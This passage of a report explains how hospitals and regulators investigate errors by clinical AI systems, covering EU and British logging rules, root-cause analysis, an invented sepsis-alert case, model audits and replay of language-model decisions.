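The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit logging duties, but they do not yet apply to hospital triggers. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include most AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, and systems for triaging emergency patients. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed these duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices.

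| Article | Who is bound | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (the developer) | Build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to risks, later monitoring and substantial changes |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer (such as a hospital) | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, report serious incidents to the provider and authorities, and keep logs under its control for at least six months |
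| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyze data on performance throughout the system's life |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 days after a death |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the times of use, the input data that led to a match and the identities of the people who checked the result. For a sepsis alert, the system's provider decides which events are relevant, and could plausibly leave out suppressed alerts or the time an alert was displayed.

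Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since faults like the one in Boston's thyroid alert can go unnoticed for years. Other laws may require longer retention, and data protection law may limit it.

Providers of medical devices use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights. They report deaths and injuries under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which is already in force. That regulation has the same 15-day and 10-day limits, and a 2-day limit for serious threats to public health. It also requires manufacturers to tell the authorities before altering a device in a way that could affect the search for the cause. For software, this is a strong reason to preserve the faulty version before installing a fix.

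The duties for devices may change again. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties would not apply directly. If the EU adopts this, the logging rules would apply to devices only through later changes to device law.

Even when companies report incidents, researchers may struggle to find those that involve AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues) examined 20 regulators' databases and found that most do not label AI devices, partly because the standard naming systems for devices have no term for them. As of May 2025, each EU country still kept its own records of adverse events, and the module for a shared database was only planned.

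### Great Britain

New rules on monitoring medical devices after sale took effect in England, Scotland and Wales on June 16, 2025. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Manufacturers must have a plan for collecting and reviewing experience with each device, and must report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency within the same time limits as in the EU. They must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, which could reveal a gradual problem that no single report would show.

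These rules bind manufacturers rather than hospitals, and they do not require a log of each AI output. Clinicians can report problems through the voluntary Yellow Card scheme. Ong and colleagues note that the public British register does not disclose device names, so it is hard for a hospital to look up a product.

DCB0160, a safety standard for introducing health software, also requires NHS organizations in England to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a list of hazards and manage safety incidents while the software is in use. A hospital could list "alert suppressed after a mistaken dismissal" as a hazard and decide to log suppressions, but the standard does not require this.

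### Which links the rules cover

The table compares these requirements with the chain from a patient's data to the outcome. None of the regimes specifically requires a record of the threshold or of suppressed alerts, or requires hospitals to link routine triggers to later treatment and outcomes. That link is therefore usually examined only after serious harm.

| Link | US software and hospital rules | FDA device rules | EU AI Act, from 2027 and 2028 | British device rules |
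|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data the model received | Values in the chart, but not which ones the model used | None | Events relevant to risk; contents not specified | None |
| Model version and score | None | Manufacturer's records of changes, but not each score | Events relevant to risk; contents not specified | Manufacturer's records of changes, but not each score |
| Threshold and suppression | None | None | Not specified | None |
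| Delivery and display | Who opened the chart, but not whether the alert arrived | None | Not specified | None |
| Staff response | Exportable feedback, for fixed-rule alerts only | None | Not specified | None |
| Orders and treatment | Medical record | None | None | None |
| Patient outcome | Medical record; analysis of adverse events | Deaths and serious injuries | Serious incidents; provider's performance data | Serious incidents and trends |
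| Connection from trigger to treatment and outcome | Only when analyzing an adverse event | Only when investigating a reportable event | Only when investigating a serious incident | Only when investigating a serious incident |

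## Finding the root causes of an AI error

A hospital that has 45 business days to explain a death needs a method of investigation as well as records. Most hospitals use root-cause analysis. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015), which the Joint Commission endorsed, describes the method in detail. "RCA2" is read as "RCA squared" and stands for "root cause analysis and action".

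### How hospitals conduct the analysis

Within 72 hours of an event, one person scores it by how serious the harm was, or could plausibly have been, and how likely the event is to happen again. Scoring possible harm lets a hospital investigate close calls, which are 10 to 300 times as common as harmful events, according to the guidance. If the score warrants a review, a team of four to six people starts within 72 hours and finishes in 30 to 45 days. The team includes an expert on the process and someone new to it. It interviews the staff and family involved, but they are not members of it.

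The team draws up a timeline, compares what happened with what should have happened, and looks for the reason behind each difference. Interviewers try to learn why an action made sense at the time to the person who took it.

The team then writes a causal statement for each contributing factor, linking a cause to its effect and the effect to the event. "The resident selected the wrong dose" is not acceptable because it doesn't explain why the resident made the error. Under the guidance, the team would instead write that the ordering screen shows the doses too close together, which makes it easier to select the wrong one. The team must also explain why a rule was broken, and a failure to act counts as a cause only if someone had a duty to act.

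Finally, the team recommends corrective actions. Strong actions, such as connectors that fit only the right tube, don't depend on anyone's memory. Software improvements and checklists are intermediate, and training, new policies, warnings and double checks are weak. On this scale, adding another AI alert after a missed diagnosis is an intermediate action at best.

AI changes how staff follow the guidance to set aside any equipment involved in an event. They can lock an infusion pump in a cupboard, but a sepsis model keeps running for other patients, and its vendor may replace it overnight. Staff therefore have to copy the model and its settings.

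The team also has to follow the error beyond the model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest tracing it through five stages: a weakness in the data or design, the model's output, how people responded, the effect on care, and the harm. They cite a study of 1,469 visits to Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found harmful recommendations from a language model in 115. Of these, 67 appeared in the final notes, so clinicians apparently kept the other 48 out.

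The main advantage of AI in an error investigation is that a team can rerun the model with one input changed, which it cannot do with a doctor's decision.

### A constructed case: the page that never came

In this invented case, a hospital's sepsis model assesses a patient with sepsis at 02:00, but no page goes out. A doctor starts antibiotics at 06:10, and the patient spends a week in intensive care.

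| Question | Finding | Indispensable record | What the team could conclude without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model assess the patient? | Yes. The score was 0.31 and the threshold 0.40 | Model server log, including runs without an alert | Only that no page arrived. The model could have crashed |
| Can the team reproduce the score? | Yes. Replay on the recorded inputs gives 0.31 | The model version and its exact inputs | That the score was low, but not what would have raised it |
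| Were the inputs right? | No. The model used a lactate of 1.4, but the laboratory had released a result of 4.6 at 01:25 | The laboratory's results, with release times | That lactate seemed normal |
| Did the wrong lactate matter? | Yes. Replay with 4.6 gives 0.52 | A working copy of the model version | That one input was wrong, but not that it prevented the alert |
| Why was the lactate wrong? | The laboratory had changed the test's code 19 days earlier. The data feed dropped the results, and the software filled in 1.4 | Change records for the laboratory and the feed | When lactate results stopped arriving, but not why |
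| Would a page have reached anyone? | No. The paging list named a doctor who was off shift | The list and the staff schedule as they stood at 02:00 | That the lost lactate explained everything, which is wrong |
| Were other patients affected? | Yes. The fault had kept 64 others below the threshold | A log of every run since the code change | Who had a lactate test, but not who should have had an alert |

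Replaying the unchanged inputs checks whether the team's copy of the system matches the live one. If that replay had given 0.36, the team would know that the two differed, perhaps in the code that prepares the data, and could not say how much of the rise to 0.52 came from the lactate.

The release time matters just as much, because if the laboratory had released the result at 02:20, the corrected replay would have used information that nobody had at 02:00. The team would then have to investigate the laboratory's delay or the model's hourly schedule.

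Correcting one input at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose a patient's heart rate and creatinine were both out of date. Correcting the heart rate alone raises the score to 0.37, and correcting creatinine alone raises it to 0.36, so neither seems to matter when tested separately. But correcting both raises the score to 0.43.

The lactate feed and the paging list pose a similar problem. If engineers had repaired only the feed, the page would have gone to a doctor at home, and if someone had corrected only the list, the model would still not have sent a page. A team that asks of each fault whether the page would have reached the right doctor without it would answer no both times and might dismiss both, so it has to test the faults together.

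The lactate of 4.6 was in the chart for almost five hours before treatment began. Interviews reveal another factor, which is not in any log. The night nurse explains that the ward stopped using its sepsis checklist when the alert went live, and that she took the lack of a page as a good sign.

To find the other patients, the team searches the log for runs in which the software filled in a lactate value although the laboratory had already released one. It finds 640 patients and recalculates their scores with the true values. Sixty-four patients besides the first would have crossed the threshold but never had an alert. Seven are still in the hospital, and a doctor should see them before the team does anything else. The paging fault affected patients whose scores were correct, so the team searches for it separately and finds 11 pages sent to doctors who were off shift.

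These replays show what the model would have calculated, but not whether an earlier page would have kept the patient out of intensive care. That depends on how quickly a doctor would have come and how well the treatment would have worked.

The team could write this causal statement about the missing lactate results: "The laboratory can change a test code without telling the team that runs the sepsis model, so the data feed dropped lactate results for 19 days, which made it more likely that a patient with sepsis would not trigger a page." The team can address each contributing factor with weaker or stronger remedies.

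| Contributing factor | Weaker action | Intermediate action | Stronger action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated code changes | Remind laboratory staff to report changes | Warn engineers when many lactate results are missing | Block a new code until the data feed recognizes it |
| A paging list that staff edit by hand | Ask a second person to check the list | Page someone else if nobody answers within five minutes | Abolish the list and take the recipient from the shift schedule |
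| Reassurance from the lack of a page | Train nurses not to rely on it | Bring back the sepsis checklist | Have the EHR require a bedside check when the model lacks an essential input |

The National Patient Safety Foundation wants each action to have one named person responsible for it, a deadline, and a way to measure success. Here, an engineer could change a test code for ten fictional patients and check that all ten pages reach the doctor on duty.

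### Auditing the model as well as the event

A root-cause analysis begins with something that went wrong. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, describe a way to look for a model's errors before and after they cause harm. It has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors define what the model is for, what benefit the hospital expects and which outcomes would be unacceptable.
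2. **Mapping.** They follow the data and the clinical work from start to finish and list how each step could fail. Engineers call this failure modes and effects analysis.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the model, test data, descriptions of the training data and earlier evaluations.
4. **Testing.** They review individual errors, compare groups of patients and deliberately alter inputs to see how the model responds.
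5. **Reflection.** They decide whether to keep, change, restrict or withdraw the model, and when to audit it again.

The paper's main example is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It was wrong in 2.5% of all cases, but an auditor who reviewed the errors noticed that many involved abnormal bones and joints. The auditor then labeled every such case in the test data and found that the model was wrong in 50% of them. This had not been visible in the overall error rate because the group was small. Possible remedies included closer monitoring and no longer using the model for these patients, but Liu and colleagues warn that excluding a group can leave it with worse care.

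They also count some correct outputs as errors if the model reached them in a flawed way. One model for detecting a collapsed lung had an AUROC of 0.94 on X-rays with a chest drain and 0.77 on X-rays without one. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

In the constructed case, mapping could have identified laboratory code changes as a risk to the sepsis model, and testing could have included a patient whose lactate result never arrived. A team cannot test everything, so it ranks the risks by severity, frequency and sometimes how easily staff would detect them. The hip fracture audit scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4. If a team multiplies such scores, a catastrophic failure that happens at most once in six months gets 4 points, the same as a minor one that happens several times a day. Liu and colleagues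 therefore use the ranking to set priorities rather than to decide whether a model is safe.

A suspicious result in a small group needs checking in a larger sample. Few clinicians have the training to do this work, and the paper leaves open who should do it.

### Explaining a general decline

Sometimes an investigation starts with a drop in accuracy on a monitoring chart rather than with a single event. The hospital then needs to know whether its patients have changed or whether the same kinds of patients now have different outcomes.

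Suppose a model's error rate has risen from 10% to 19%. Last year 20% of patients were 65 or older, and the model was wrong for 30% of them and 5% of younger patients. This year 40% are 65 or older, and the model is wrong for 40% of them and still 5% of younger patients. An analyst can calculate what the overall error rate would have been if only the share of older patients had changed, or only the error rate among them.

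| | Last year's error rate in each age group | This year's error rate in each age group |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's mix of ages | 10% | 12% |
| This year's mix of ages | 15% | 19% |

To get the 15%, the analyst reweights last year's patients to match this year's age mix. Each older patient counts as 2 (40% divided by 20%) and each younger one as 0.75 (60% divided by 80%).

The effect of the age mix depends on the order of the changes. It adds 5 points if it changes first and 7 if it changes second. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, take the average over every possible order, which is called the Shapley value:

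Age mix: ½ × [(15 − 10) + (19 − 12)] = 6 points

Relation to the outcome: ½ × [(12 − 10) + (19 − 15)] = 3 points

The two parts add up to the full 9 points. With more variables, software estimates the weights by learning to distinguish last year's patients from this year's. The amount of computation grows quickly, since ten possible changes have 1,024 combinations.

The method assumes that the analyst knows which variables influence which and has data on all of them. It also assumes that each part of the process can change independently. Finally, every kind of patient seen this year must also appear in last year's data, because the analyst cannot reweight patients missing from that data.

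The need to know causes and effects is easy to overlook. If more patients have both sepsis and high lactate, sepsis may have become more common, or the hospital may now be admitting more patients with high lactate for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical example in which two such explanations produce exactly the same loss of accuracy, so investigators cannot tell from the data alone which is right.

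The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from four Midwestern hospitals, leaving out some of the older patients, and applied it to 250 patients from four Southern hospitals. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of the rise to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the loss of accuracy by 36.6%. The method therefore found a problem that the researchers had planted, but nobody knows the correct shares for the other variables.

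The method in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) works without a complete diagram of causes. It changes the patients first and the relation to the outcome last, so it would divide the 9 points in the example into 5 and 4. It then estimates, with confidence intervals, how well a change in each variable explains where accuracy fell. The analyst still has to assume what form each change took, for example that some diagnoses influence others. The method also doesn't break down the part of the drop due to basic characteristics such as age.

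Once the variable behind an error is found, the remedy depends on why that variable changed. If a readmission model works poorly because one diagnosis has become more common, Feng and colleagues suggest that retraining may help. If doctors have only started recording the diagnosis differently, it may be better to change how they record it.

In the constructed case, the lost lactate results could make the statistics misleading. Before the code change, a missing lactate was usually reassuring, as an old one was in Bern. Afterward, a patient with a missing lactate could be at any level of risk. The same recorded inputs are now associated with more sepsis, so either method could report a changed relation to the outcome, although the disease has not changed. Retraining the model on those 19 days of data would teach it to predict sepsis without lactate, so the hospital should check the data feed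 first. Treatment feedback can also look like a changed relation.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents SHIFT, a method for finding the patients most affected when a model's performance drops. It tests SHIFT on a readmission model trained at an academic hospital and applied at a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little access to other care. The readmission rate was 12.4% at the academic hospital and 18.5% at the safety-net hospital. Accuracy fell sharply among patients with many emergency visits, probably because people at the two hospitals use emergency departments for different reasons. Investigators could use a result like this to choose which charts to read.

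### When replay gives a different answer

A sepsis model that uses no random numbers should give the same score every time from the same data, but a language model may give different answers because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Its answers may also differ because the vendor has changed the model without changing its name, or because someone has updated a guideline that the system retrieves. Some systems also remember earlier conversations, which can affect later answers. Noori and colleagues recommend logging the retrieved text, copies of the system's memory and any edits made to the model while it was in use. Even with these records, investigators may not get the same words again, as the repeated answers in San Diego suggest.

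Investigators can still measure how often an error occurs. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which retrieved the wrong patient's potassium result, recommended potassium for a patient whose level was already too high. Investigators replay the final step 20 times with the wrong result and get the dangerous advice 7 times, so a single replay could easily have missed it. In 20 runs with the right result, they never get it. The wrong result therefore probably contributed, although the true error rate with the right result could still be as high as 14%.

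In a long case, investigators must also find the step that went wrong. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ClinTraj, a method that replays a hospital stay in stages. At each stage, the AI sees only the results available by then and its own earlier decisions, and recommends tests, treatments and where the patient should go next. A language model judges every decision, and clinicians rate a sample to correct the model's estimates.

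The team tested seven systems on 96 heart patients from a Chinese hospital, and four of those systems on 96 patients from a US database and on 108 published cases. The table covers only runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis.

| Source | Runs with at least one decision that could cause moderate or severe harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 42.9% to 66.9% |
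| US database | 76.2% | 59.5% to 87.5% |
| Published cases | 39.6% | 25.8% to 55.3% |

At the Chinese hospital, the most common failure was leaving out an urgent action. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of runs there, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision. A hospital that investigates only wrong diagnoses would miss these cases.

The recommendations never affected a real patient. If the AI ordered a test the real doctors had not, it received no result, which may have made some later decisions worse. Harm is also hard to judge. Ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the harm was at least moderate was only 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language-model judge classified 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinicians' ratings. In a real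 investigation, several people should therefore independently judge where the first unsafe step occurred.

ClinTraj's rules against hindsight would suit any root-cause analysis. Reviewers know the final diagnosis, but they judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. They accept reasonable alternatives and don't penalize the AI for missing a diagnosis that the evidence did not yet support.

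Chen and colleagues also went back to the first unsafe or unacceptable decision in 150 runs and tried different corrections from that point. Only telling the AI to reconsider fixed 24.8% of the errors. Explaining the problem and the right action fixed 73.6%, but a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe decision followed in 30.2% of those runs, compared with 19.7% when the AI was only told to reconsider. One possible reason is that the AI kept following the correction after new results had made it outdated. An investigator who tests a fix should therefore replay the later steps too.

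### Does root-cause analysis work?

In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) describe a patient who received the wrong lens in a cataract operation. Investigators blamed the presence of two lenses in the room and a failed double check. The hospital responded with a new protocol, training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient.

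The paper argues that the name "root cause analysis" encourages people to look for one cause, and that timelines encourage them to tell a simple story. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of investigations in community mental health services, finds that the main criticism there is also that investigations oversimplify causes. The National Patient Safety Foundation agrees that the name is misleading and kept it only because hospitals were used to it. It tells teams to keep looking after they find one contributing factor. In the constructed case, a team that stopped at the lactate code would not have fixed the paging list or the missing checklist.

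Weak remedies are a more serious problem because the guidance cannot make a hospital pay for strong ones. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* cites a study by Kellogg and colleagues in which root-cause analyses most commonly led to training and reinforcing existing policies. Peerally and colleagues report estimates that hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of recommended actions. They also note that local teams often lack specialist training and may stop at a cause that suits everyone. With AI, a hospital may find it convenient to blame the vendor, and the vendor to blame the users.

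Replay offers a partial answer because engineers can test a repair to the lactate feed on the records of the 65 affected patients before installing it, checking that their scores cross the threshold. A team investigating a wrong lens has no comparable test. Searching the logs also partly meets Peerally and colleagues' recommendation to look for patterns across many events. But replay covers only the software, and because that is the easiest part to test, it may draw attention away from staffing or the ward's decision to drop its checklist. No study cited here has tested whether investigations with AI logs prevent more harm than those without.

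### When the vendor controls the model

Many people and companies can contribute to one failure, and some are outside the hospital's control. Peerally and colleagues warn that investigators may then hold only the hospital responsible. An AI vendor may also refuse to reveal its code or training data.

For many investigations, the hospital doesn't need full access to the model. Liu and colleagues argue that testing a model on new cases provides most of the benefit of full access, and that vendors should make this possible. In the constructed case, the team only needs to run the old version with a lactate of 1.4 and then 4.6, without knowing how the model combines its inputs. The vendor could run the test itself while hospital staff watch.

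If the vendor refuses, the team can look for similar patients from before the code change. If most of those with a lactate near 4.6 scored above 0.40, and most of those near 1.4 scored below it, the lost result probably mattered. This evidence is weaker because the patients will differ in other ways. Running a newer version is a poor substitute because it may treat lactate differently.

Outside testing can show that a model fails for patients with abnormal bones, but not whether the training data contained too few such patients. It also cannot explain an input that the vendor adds in secret. In such cases the report should state that the cause inside the model is unknown, and the hospital can still restrict the model's use or switch it off. The hospital should also send the vendor its findings, within the confidentiality rules, because the same fault may affect other hospitals.

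### What to secure on the first day

Staff should first care for the patient and protect others. If the fault may still be active, the wards need to know that they cannot rely on the alert. The investigator should then ask the IT department and the vendor, in writing, to stop deleting relevant records and to save a copy of the AI's current version before any update.

| Evidence | Why it cannot wait |
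|---|---|
| A working copy of the model version, its data-preparation code, threshold and suppression rules | An update may replace them |
| The model server's entries for every run on the patient, with the exact inputs | The hospital may keep full inputs only briefly |
| Original laboratory results and vital signs, with times of measurement, release and correction | Later corrections may overwrite them |
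| The paging list and staff schedule as they stood at the time | Staff change them every day |
| The alert table, paging log and EHR audit log for everyone who used the chart | Each system may delete its records on a different schedule |
| Recent changes to software, laboratory codes and alert settings | Some changes may exist only in messages or people's memories |
| For a language model, the full prompt, settings, retrieved text, memory and intermediate steps | Replay may not recreate them |
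| Separate accounts from the staff involved and, if they are willing, the patient or family | People forget details and influence one another's memories |

If the investigator has time to copy only two of these before the next shift, they should be the paging list and the model version with its settings. In the constructed case, the laboratory would probably still have the lactate result a month later, but the paging list could change by morning.
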